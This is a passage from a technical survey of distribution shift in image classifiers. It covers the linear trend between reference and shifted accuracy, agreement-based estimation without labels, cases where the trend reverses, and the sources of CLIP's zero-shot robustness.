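If κ = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7. The probit of 90% is 1.282, and 0.7 · 1.282 = 0.897, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 81.5%. For 80%, the probit is 0.842, the product is 0.589 and the shifted accuracy is about 72%. If λ/(γσ) is 0.5 and d is 100,000, then with 95% probability the second term changes the 81.5% by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If d is 100, the change could be nearly 4 points.

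The theorem assumes that the data form two round clouds of points. Real images do not, and Miller and colleagues do not claim that they do. The theorem's line always passes through the point where reference and shifted accuracy are both 50%, whereas lines fitted to real datasets have other intercepts. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, although nearest neighbours and a nonlinear method based on random features followed the same line in a simulation.

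*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* offers a different explanation, based on how similar the models are. It shows that the trend is nearly linear if images are about as likely to occur in either dataset and a weaker model is rarely right about an image when a stronger one is wrong. A model trained on very different data could break the second condition by making different mistakes.

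### How pretraining data can break the line

The theorem requires θ to be independent of Δ. Pretraining data can break this condition if they contain information about the shift. For example, if the shift is from photographs to sketches, captioned sketches in the pretraining data could teach a model which lines and shapes identify an object in a drawing. θ would then point partly along Δ, and the second term would no longer be negligible.

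Suppose θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is 0.3 for a pretrained model with 90% reference accuracy, while λ/(γσ) is still 0.5. The second term adds 0.15 to the 0.897 predicted by the line, which raises shifted accuracy from 81.5% to about 85.2%, an effective robustness of +3.7 points. The model would not get this gain if its pretraining data were broad but uninformative about this shift. This fits the finding that ImageNet pretraining changed the trend on wildlife photographs but not on satellite images.

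### Changes in covariance

The theorem assumes that the reference data vary equally in all directions. Real image data vary much more in some directions than others, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. A linear classifier's reference accuracy is then Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)). Adding isotropic noise, which has the same variance s² in every direction, changes it to

Φ( θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²) )

How much this reduces accuracy depends on θ. A classifier that relies on directions with little variation loses more accuracy, because even moderate noise is large compared with the original variation there. Two classifiers with equal reference accuracy can thus have different accuracies under the shift. If the shift only multiplies Σ by a constant, every classifier's probit-transformed accuracy changes by the same factor, so the linear trend still holds.

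Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they added isotropic Gaussian noise to the test images, the accuracy trend had an R² of 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.93. A change in covariance is therefore a plausible cause of this failure, but the result does not give a general rule for recognising shifts where the trend doesn't hold. Miller and colleagues also found that the same types of corruption produced straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

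### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 shows how misleading ρ can be when there is no trend. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and differs in staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% reference accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

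We can still fit a line to this scatter and calculate ρ for each model. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang et al., 2022) reports a slope of 0.373, an intercept of 0.046 and an R² of 0.263 for models from the same testbed. At 95% reference accuracy, this line predicts about 74.5% on the new hospital. The best of the models just described would have a ρ of about +20 points and the worst about −25, although all are ordinary models trained on the same data.

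Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed the scatter. Strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. The scatter may be partly because patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so the test set has less independent information than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this by filling CIFAR-10 sets with altered copies of a few images. The scatter increased much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

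### When better reference accuracy means worse shifted accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the trend on Camelyon17 can slope downwards. They started from ten networks trained with different random seeds, froze the features and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that made the layers rely on different features, which widened the range of accuracies. Within a single network, shifted accuracy often rose with reference accuracy up to a point and then fell.

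Earlier studies could miss the downward trend because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the last layers trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks in one plot, the trend disappeared. The points formed a nearly vertical line because the models had similar reference accuracies but very different shifted accuracies, as in a large study by Wenzel and colleagues. Selecting models by reference accuracy also hides the trend, since it discards models with better shifted accuracy but somewhat lower reference accuracy.

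The Camelyon17 experiment varied only the last layer, and the ordinary models covered a narrow range of reference accuracy. However, Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets with standard training methods and found inverse correlations of varying degrees on four. One of these was Waterbirds, a standard test of whether a classifier relies on misleading features. They did not estimate how common such cases are.

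A downward trend can arise from spurious features, which predict the class in the reference data but not reliably in the shifted data. Teney and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others are copies of the label, with more noise added in some datasets than in others. Using a copy that is accurate in the reference data reduces the error there, but if the copy is much noisier in the shifted data, the weight the model has given it increases the error on that data. Adding such features one at a time therefore improves reference performance and worsens shifted performance.

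Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels can turn a positive correlation between reference and shifted accuracy into a negative one. They trained more than 400 models on a version of the FMoW satellite images with an artificial correlation between region and class. With correct labels, reference and shifted accuracy rose together. With label noise at a probability of 0.5, models that fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, had a negative correlation. Models that did not fit them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks, still had a positive correlation, though a weaker one than with correct labels.

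The spurious correlation did not reverse the trend by itself. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, the trend again became negative only at higher levels of label noise. To memorise a wrong label, a model must distinguish that example from others, and it can do so using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Relying on these features does little harm as long as they stay as they were in training, but it makes the model sensitive to shifts that change them.

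Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses n nuisance features, with weights between t and M in absolute value, and the shift on average pushes these features against the weights by at least a. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input in the positive class. The shift changes each nuisance feature independently, with random variation of scale σ. If C is at most n·t·a, then for any input that the classifier puts in the positive class, the probability that the shift reverses the prediction is at least

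1 − exp( −n(ta − C/n)² / (2σ²M²) )

The average push grows in proportion to n, while the random variations partly cancel and grow only with √n. A classifier that uses many nuisance features is therefore very likely to fail under such a shift. In their linear simulations, reference accuracy rose with more training data, but when the labels were noisy, accuracy under shift fell because a larger dataset also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

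Teney and colleagues propose an informal ordering of these patterns by the size of the shift. Small shifts such as ImageNetV2 give an upward line. As more of the useful features become misleading, the trend weakens and may reverse, and under an extreme shift no model performs well. Where a new dataset falls in this ordering is hard to predict, so they recommend tracking performance on several distributions during development. A good baseline should also include models from different stages of training, since a reversal may not show up among fully trained models alone.

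### Groups of images hidden by a good fit

A high R² shows that a baseline can predict average shifted accuracy, but not that the models avoid spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the upward trend disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the trend, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. The datasets where ρ works best may therefore miss an important failure, reliance on spurious features.

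Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures within datasets where accuracy on shifted data rises with reference accuracy overall. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for images on which models with higher reference accuracy do worse. It found subsets whose images share recognisable content, and some subsets covered more than half of the shifted set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, describes chest X-ray models that were among the best at one hospital but the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high.

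OODSelect searches for images that reverse the trend, so the search itself partly explains why it finds some. The finding is more serious because the subsets are large and the images in them share content, and a real user might have mostly images of that kind. When the shifted data include identifiable groups, such as patients with a particular condition, it is worth plotting the trend for each group as well as for the whole set.

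### Testing the trend without labels

All the checks so far need labels for the shifted images, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to test the trend with unlabelled images by measuring agreement, the share of images for which two models predict the same class. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. But for neural networks, the line relating shifted agreement to reference agreement is often nearly the same as the line relating shifted accuracy to reference accuracy.

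When the accuracies had a strong linear trend, with an R² of at least 0.95, the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. On FMoW, for instance, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. The match was less close on CIFAR-10.2, with slopes of 0.768 and 0.839. When the accuracy trend was weak, with an R² of 0.75 or less, the agreement trend was weak too. On Camelyon17, for example, R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement.

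The simpler version of their method, ALine-S, works as follows.

1. Collect several neural networks trained on the reference data, a labelled reference test set and a set of unlabelled shifted images.
2. For every pair of networks, calculate the agreement on the reference images and on the shifted images.
3. Apply the probit transform to all agreements and fit a line, which gives a slope a, an intercept b and R².
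4. If R² is low, conclude that the accuracy trend probably doesn't hold either, and do not rely on the estimates.
5. If R² is high, estimate each network's shifted accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b).

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.972 · 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which gives an estimated shifted accuracy of 70.7%. The line fitted to the true accuracies has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and gives 68.7%, so the estimate is about two points too high.

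A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on shifted images. Write P for the probit transform, and Aᵢ and Gᵢⱼ for the reference accuracy of network i and its reference agreement with network j, with a prime for the shifted values. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then for every pair

½ [P(A′ᵢ) + P(A′ⱼ)] = P(G′ᵢⱼ) + a · ( ½ [P(Aᵢ) + P(Aⱼ)] − P(Gᵢⱼ) )

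The right-hand side can be calculated without labels for the shifted data. With n networks, there are n(n − 1)/2 of these equations for n unknown accuracies, and least squares finds the values that fit them best. A unique solution requires at least three networks.

In Baek and colleagues' tests, ALine-D had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 (another reproduction of CIFAR-10), 1.3 on FMoW and 2.1 on ImageNetV2. A competing method based on the models' confidence had an error of only 1.1 on ImageNetV2. ALine-D's errors rose to about 5 points on iWildCam and 5.5 on Camelyon17, where the trend failed, but a user could have told from the agreement line's low R² that the estimates were unreliable. Checkpoints from a single training run can replace separately trained networks, but the estimates are less precise, with errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

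Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. On simulated fog, random forests and several other older methods followed the accuracy line, but their agreement lines had different slopes and intercepts. The method also depends on the networks making sufficiently different mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading feature, they can keep agreeing on shifted images while their accuracy falls, and the estimates will be too high. Labels for even a small sample of shifted images would help detect this.

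### Agreement among fine-tuned foundation models

Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because brief training changes the pretrained weights only a little. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines three ways to make the copies differ: starting the last layer from random weights, changing the order of the training images, and training each copy on a different 10% of the data. The main image experiments used linear probes trained on a CLIP model.

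Only random starting weights reliably gave matching lines for accuracy and agreement. With a changed order or different subsets, the copies agreed almost as often on shifted images as on reference images, so the agreement line was too close to the line of equal performance. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of ALine-D was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random starting weights, 37.0% with a changed order and 35.9% with different subsets. Fine-tuning of CLIP often starts from the caption embeddings, which are the same for every copy, so someone who wants to use agreement would need to train additional copies from random last layers.

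Even with suitable copies, the results for images were mixed. ALine-D's average error was 2.0% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but 8.4% on ImageNetV2, where the confidence-based method's was 3.0%. These figures exclude datasets where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, including iWildCam and Camelyon17. The method was more accurate for language models. Fine-tuned versions of OPT, GPT and Llama models followed a single accuracy line in question answering and text classification despite different pretraining data, whereas vision models with different pretraining often follow different lines.

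Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy for different pretrained models used zero-shot. Even if it did, ALine-S places every model on the estimated line, so a model's estimated effective robustness ρ would be zero by construction if that line were the baseline. ALine-D uses a model's own agreements, but its equations still assume that all the models share one line. Agreement can therefore help check whether the baseline models follow a trend, but measuring how far a zero-shot model lies above that trend requires labelled shifted images.

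## How well zero-shot models keep their accuracy

Almost every model in the 2020 testbed had been trained on ImageNet at some stage. The results therefore couldn't show whether deep networks always generalise badly to new data or whether training on ImageNet leads them to learn patterns that fail elsewhere. Radford and colleagues could investigate this with CLIP, which can recognise ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet.

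### The 2021 experiment

OpenAI trained eight CLIP models on the same captioned web images. Five had ResNet image encoders, ranging from a ResNet-50 to an enlarged version that used about 64 times as much computation. The other three used vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the size of the transformer (base or large) and the width of a patch in pixels. OpenAI then trained ViT-L/14 for one more pass through the data, using images 336 pixels wide. This version performed best, with a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet.

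Radford and colleagues used seven shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the two sets of video frames. For the video sets, they averaged the accuracy on single frames with the accuracy under the worst-answer rule. They then averaged accuracy over all seven sets and compared this average with accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes, using a line fitted to existing ImageNet models on the logit scale. This measures effective robustness (ρ) only for the average of the seven shifts, which include ImageNet-A, where a single line fits poorly.

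All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. They reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. If β is the shifted accuracy that the baseline trend predicts for a model, the reduction can be written as

share of the gap closed = ρ / (reference accuracy − β)

A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on the seven shifted sets as on ImageNet. It averaged about 40% accuracy on the shifted sets, which implies about 88% on the matching ImageNet classes and a gap of roughly 48 points. Closing 75% of such a gap would leave about 12 points.

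### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy

The ResNet-101 is a convenient comparison because its ImageNet accuracy equals that of the best CLIP model. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports its scores on each dataset. The table compares them with CLIP's, and the video rows show the average of the two scoring methods.

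| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | +74.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 62.8% | 92.3% | +29.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 53.1% | 91.9% | +38.8 |

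Another table in the same paper lists the ResNet-101's ImageNet accuracy as 77.4%, so the two models may differ by about a point, which is too little to affect the larger differences.

Each difference is close to CLIP's effective robustness if the ResNet-101 lies on the baseline trend. The ResNet-101 does lie on the trend for ImageNetV2, where Recht and colleagues' line gives 64.4% for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is therefore almost 6 points, compared with a highest value of 2.1 in the 2020 testbed.

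ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, so the table shows directly what share of the gap CLIP closed. The gap shrinks from 11.9 points to 6.1 on ImageNetV2, or by about half, and from 51 points to 16 on ImageNet-Sketch, or by about 69%. The same calculation does not work for ImageNet-R, where CLIP scores higher than on ImageNet but has to choose among only 200 classes.

The difference is largest on ImageNet-A, but it is also least informative there. The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and a ResNet-101 is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP's average advantage over the ResNet-101 falls from 39 points to 33.

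### Writing class names for each dataset

Part of CLIP's advantage comes from better class descriptions. The two video sets have broader classes than ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues scored ImageNet classifiers on each broad class by taking the highest score among the ImageNet classes that belong to it. This works badly for "person" in YTBB-Robust, because the only matching ImageNet classes are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, users can write a caption for a person instead.

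Radford and colleagues found that using each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points, even though its makers designed its classes to overlap closely with ImageNet's.

The CLIP scores in the table above appear to include these gains. A linear probe trained on ImageNet scored 66.2% on ObjectNet, which the paper reports as a drop of 3.8 points, so zero-shot CLIP must have scored 70.0% with ImageNet's class names. On the video sets, the probe averaged 83.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 65.9% on YTBB-Robust. It made no significant difference there, so zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet's classes must have had similar scores, and the new names added roughly 9 and 26 points. With the 2.3 points gained on ObjectNet, the average gain over the seven sets is about 5 points, which matches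 the reported figure.

With ImageNet's classes, CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-101 on YTBB-Robust is therefore about 13 points instead of 39. Renaming the classes is useful in practice, but it does not make the image encoder less sensitive to the shift. Most of CLIP's overall advantage remains without renaming. Even if the 75% reduction includes the full 5 points, they account for only about a tenth of a 48-point gap.

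Tuning the captions on ImageNet has much less effect. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled training images to search automatically for words to put before each class name. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 59.9% to 61.8% but left ImageNet-R accuracy at 60.5%.

### Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy

A large ρ does not guarantee the highest accuracy under distribution shift. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) had the highest ImageNet accuracy in Radford and colleagues' 2021 comparison, at 88.3%, 12 points above CLIP.

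| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 77.2% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP was more accurate on drawings and other renditions, and slightly more accurate on ObjectNet even with ImageNet's class names. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, the EfficientNet was ten points more accurate despite its much lower effective robustness. CLIP also led on both video sets with the datasets' own class names, but with ImageNet's classes the two models would have been about equal on YTBB-Robust, and the EfficientNet slightly ahead on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

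### Why a zero-shot model might be more robust

Radford and colleagues suggest that zero-shot CLIP keeps its accuracy because it cannot exploit patterns specific to ImageNet, only those that its own training data share with the test sets. Their experiment does not establish this, because CLIP also differed from the ImageNet models in the size and variety of its training data and in learning from captions. They acknowledge that either difference could make a model more robust, whether or not it is fine-tuned. They did find that most of CLIP's advantage disappeared when they trained a linear probe on ImageNet.

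CLIP's development also used some task data. The team repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while deciding how to build the model. This may have raised the scores somewhat above what they would be on an entirely new task, but it is unlikely to explain a 35-point advantage on sketches.

### Smaller CLIP models and synthetic shifts

Wang and colleagues tested six smaller CLIP models on the same natural shifts and on synthetic ones. They could compare four of the models with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture, but these four were about 15 to 17 points less accurate on ImageNet than the classifiers.

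The table shows some of the results. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Stylized ImageNet changes the appearance of ImageNet images with style transfer. ResNet-50x16 is one of CLIP's enlarged ResNets and has no matching ImageNet classifier.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
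| ResNet-50, ImageNet classifier | 76.1% | 62.7% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 52.6% | 60.5% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 12.7% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet classifier | 78.7% | 71.2% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 55.7% | 69.3% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50x16, CLIP | 70.7% | 64.1% | 79.2% | 58.9% | 41.4% | 20.5% |

On the natural shifts, all six CLIP models had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP ResNet-50 also had higher accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 on every natural set except ImageNetV2. Wang and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but in their results the CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer, scored lower than its ImageNet counterpart on five of the seven sets, though by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that copies of test images in CLIP's pretraining data explain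 part of the natural-shift results, but this could not explain the ObjectNet results, because ObjectNet's images are newer than CLIP's training data.

CLIP showed no comparable gain on the synthetic shifts. In every matched pair, it was less accurate on both ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues call this a significant drop in robustness, but the drop is in accuracy on the shifted images. On ImageNet-C, the four CLIP models were 10 to 16 points behind, a gap similar to or smaller than their deficit on unmodified images, and the paper also reports comparable effective robustness. CLIP's ResNet-50x16, a much larger network than the ordinary ResNet-50, scored 2 points higher on ImageNet-C despite being 5 points less accurate on ImageNet. CLIP's unusual robustness to natural shifts therefore does not extend to these corruptions, but they do not lower its accuracy more than its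 ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

CLIP does worse on ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's prediction changes as a small perturbation varies, for example when an image gradually becomes brighter or tilts. In each matched pair, CLIP's predictions changed about twice as often as the ImageNet classifier's. ImageNet-P measures stability, so neither shifted accuracy nor ρ applies.

### Misleading text in an image

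Text written on an image also misleads CLIP much more than it misleads ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 22.6%, and it predicted the written class on 40% of the images. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, and it almost never predicted the written class.

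When images contain written words, CLIP loses far more accuracy than an ImageNet classifier does, so its lower starting accuracy cannot explain the result. The ViT-B/32 version was less vulnerable, dropping from 63.4% to 45.1%. The effect probably occurs because CLIP learned to match images with words, so its image encoder responds to written words as well as to the objects they name. It is worth testing for when classifying product photographs, street scenes or scanned pages, which often contain words.

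### A larger group of CLIP models

Both studies above used only OpenAI's CLIP models, which share one training set. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. Many of the CLIP models came from other developers and were trained on other data, such as subsets of LAION, a public dataset of captioned web images. The training sets ranged from 3 million to 2 billion images.

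The study used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images for characteristics such as an unusual pose, a small object or a partly visible one. For each characteristic, it plotted accuracy on the images with that label against accuracy on the whole set, using the probit scale. This measures a form of effective robustness and can show which kinds of image CLIP handles well, but it does not test CLIP on data from a new source, because both accuracies come from ImageNet's validation set.

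CLIP models were generally more robust for six of the ten characteristics: subcategory, smaller objects, larger objects, colour, shape and texture. They were less robust to unusual poses and partial views, and followed the other models' trend for backgrounds. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, an earlier study by Tu, Deng and Gedeon, found the same pattern with 51 CLIP models. The pattern is therefore not specific to OpenAI's models, although many of the 84 models share data or architecture and so are not independent tests.

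CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in shape, while those trained on OpenAI's dataset were more robust to changes in background and pose. This held regardless of the size of the LAION subset. Two CLIP models with equal ImageNet accuracy can therefore have different weaknesses.

Tu and colleagues also tested images in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. Among correct answers, CLIP models followed the shape more often than the other groups of models. This may help with sketches and other renditions, which keep an object's outline but change its texture. The researchers did not test whether the preference for shape causes the higher accuracy on renditions, and larger models did not necessarily rely more on shape.

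Low confidence can help users spot CLIP's mistakes on shifted images if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An earlier study found CLIP well calibrated, but Tu and colleagues found that this depended on the training data. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet models. After Tu and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence using half of ImageNet's validation set, CLIP models were better calibrated than the others on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. This rescaling requires labelled images, but they can come from the reference distribution.

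### Multimodal language models

Tu and colleagues also compared CLIP with LLaVA, a system that connects a frozen image encoder to a language model and answers questions about images. They tested six versions of LLaVA, pairing each of two encoders (CLIP's ViT-L/14 and a related model, SigLIP) with each of three language models. The test set, ImageNet-D, contains AI-generated images with varied backgrounds, textures and materials, and each question offered four classes.

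LLaVA could be more accurate than CLIP alone in difficult categories. The comparison covers only accuracy under shift, so it does not show whether LLaVA has higher effective robustness. Choosing among four classes is also much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, and generated images are not a natural shift.

### Where zero-shot CLIP fails

Zero-shot CLIP scores 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits and one of the easiest tests in computer vision. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the pixels scores 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining data and found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation. Its training set is so varied that most test images resemble something in it, but that doesn't help with tasks whose images don't.

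The 88% is the best CLIP model's score. The smaller ViT-B/16 scored only 56% on MNIST, although it was more accurate on ImageNet than a CLIP ResNet that scored 75% on MNIST. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance on such a different task. A linear probe on the best model reached 99.2%, so the image encoder does separate the digits, and the errors come from matching them to captions.

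CLIP reads printed text much better than handwriting. It is also weak on photographed house numbers, with 51% accuracy against 96.4% for the best specialised system at the time. CLIP's ViT-L/14 model scored 58.8% on a two-class test of detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. It scored 23.1% on a four-way choice about the distance to the nearest car, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. These results are plain accuracies, with no baseline trend for comparison.

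## Testing whether the advantage comes from the training data

Zero-shot CLIP reads MNIST's digits badly because its training data contain almost nothing like them. Its high accuracy on sketches and toys could have the opposite explanation, since the web is full of sketches and toys. But CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, and each of them could raise its effective robustness (ρ):

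- It learns from captions, and users describe the classes in words.
- It uses a contrastive loss.
- It has not trained on ImageNet.
- Its training images vary more in content and style than ImageNet's.
- Its training data may include copies of the test images, or many images in the same style.

The amount of data is a less likely cause, because models trained on different amounts of the same data fall on one line when accuracy under shift is plotted against in-distribution accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences from ordinary models is responsible.

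### The same images with captions and with labels

Alex Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They needed images with both class labels and natural captions, so they traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and retrieved their titles, descriptions and tags. They called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. The text contains the class name for 94% of its images. They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions and a second ResNet-50 on the labels.

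On most natural shifts, both models followed the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Training on the best captions gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Half a million captions might be too few to learn much from language, so the team also started from the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* also reports no effective robustness for the ImageNet-Captions models. That confirms the measurement but is not an independent replication, because Fang and colleagues supplied the trained models.

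The team also ran the reverse experiment by removing most of the language from a dataset that produces robust models when CLIP is trained on it. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They first trained an image encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two distorted versions of the same picture. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and trained the encoder as an ordinary classifier with the matched names as labels.

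This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC-15M. Their effective robustness was also similar. A model can therefore have CLIP's robustness without a language model, as long as its images come from a suitable source. The captions still mattered indirectly, because they supplied the labels. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied dataset without asking people to label it.

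### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Prompt wording did not explain the advantage either. In over a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues changed the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and put random words around the class names. Some wordings raised ρ, but only because they lowered accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally inaccurate on reference and shifted images. These experiments kept ImageNet's classes, so they do not contradict the five-point gain that Radford and colleagues got by writing new class names for each dataset.

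To test whether the loss explained the advantage, the team evaluated models trained on ImageNet's images with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing images without captions. These models had little or no effective robustness. The CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions also had none, although they used CLIP's loss.

These results leave the source of the images as the main explanation, but they come from low-accuracy models and only a few datasets. They also don't show which property of the images matters.

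### Six sources of captioned images

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (captioned images from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photos), and WIT (from Wikipedia). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source.

On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line. On the other shifts the sources differed, and none was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock all did well on ImageNet-R. WIT, which comes from carefully edited pages, was not generally better than sources with little filtering. The robustness a dataset provides therefore depends on the shift, as a model's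 robustness does.

Nguyen and colleagues found that combining data sources doesn't give a model all the strengths of each source. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the lines for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate line. As the share of LAION increased, the line moved smoothly from YFCC's to LAION's.

Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave accuracies on the same line as a single model trained on both. Researchers can therefore predict how adding a source would change robustness without training a model on the combined data.

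### Why a mixture lies in between

Nguyen and colleagues explain the intermediate line with a two-class setting like the one in Miller and colleagues' theorem. An example with label y is yθ plus random noise, where the vector θ describes how the classes differ in the training data. The reference test set has its own vector θ₁ and signal-to-noise ratio r₁, and the shifted test set has θ₂ and r₂. For a linear classifier trained on these data, the probit-transformed accuracy on test set i is approximately

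Φ⁻¹(accuracyᵢ) = c · cos(θᵢ, θ) · rᵢ

where c depends on the amount of data and the training method. Dividing the expression for the shifted set by the one for the reference set removes c and gives the slope of the line:

slope = ( cos(θ₂, θ) · r₂ ) / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · r₁ )

For a given pair of test sets, the slope depends only on θ, which comes from the training distribution. Training on two sources makes θ a weighted average of their vectors, so the slope falls between the slopes from training on each source alone.

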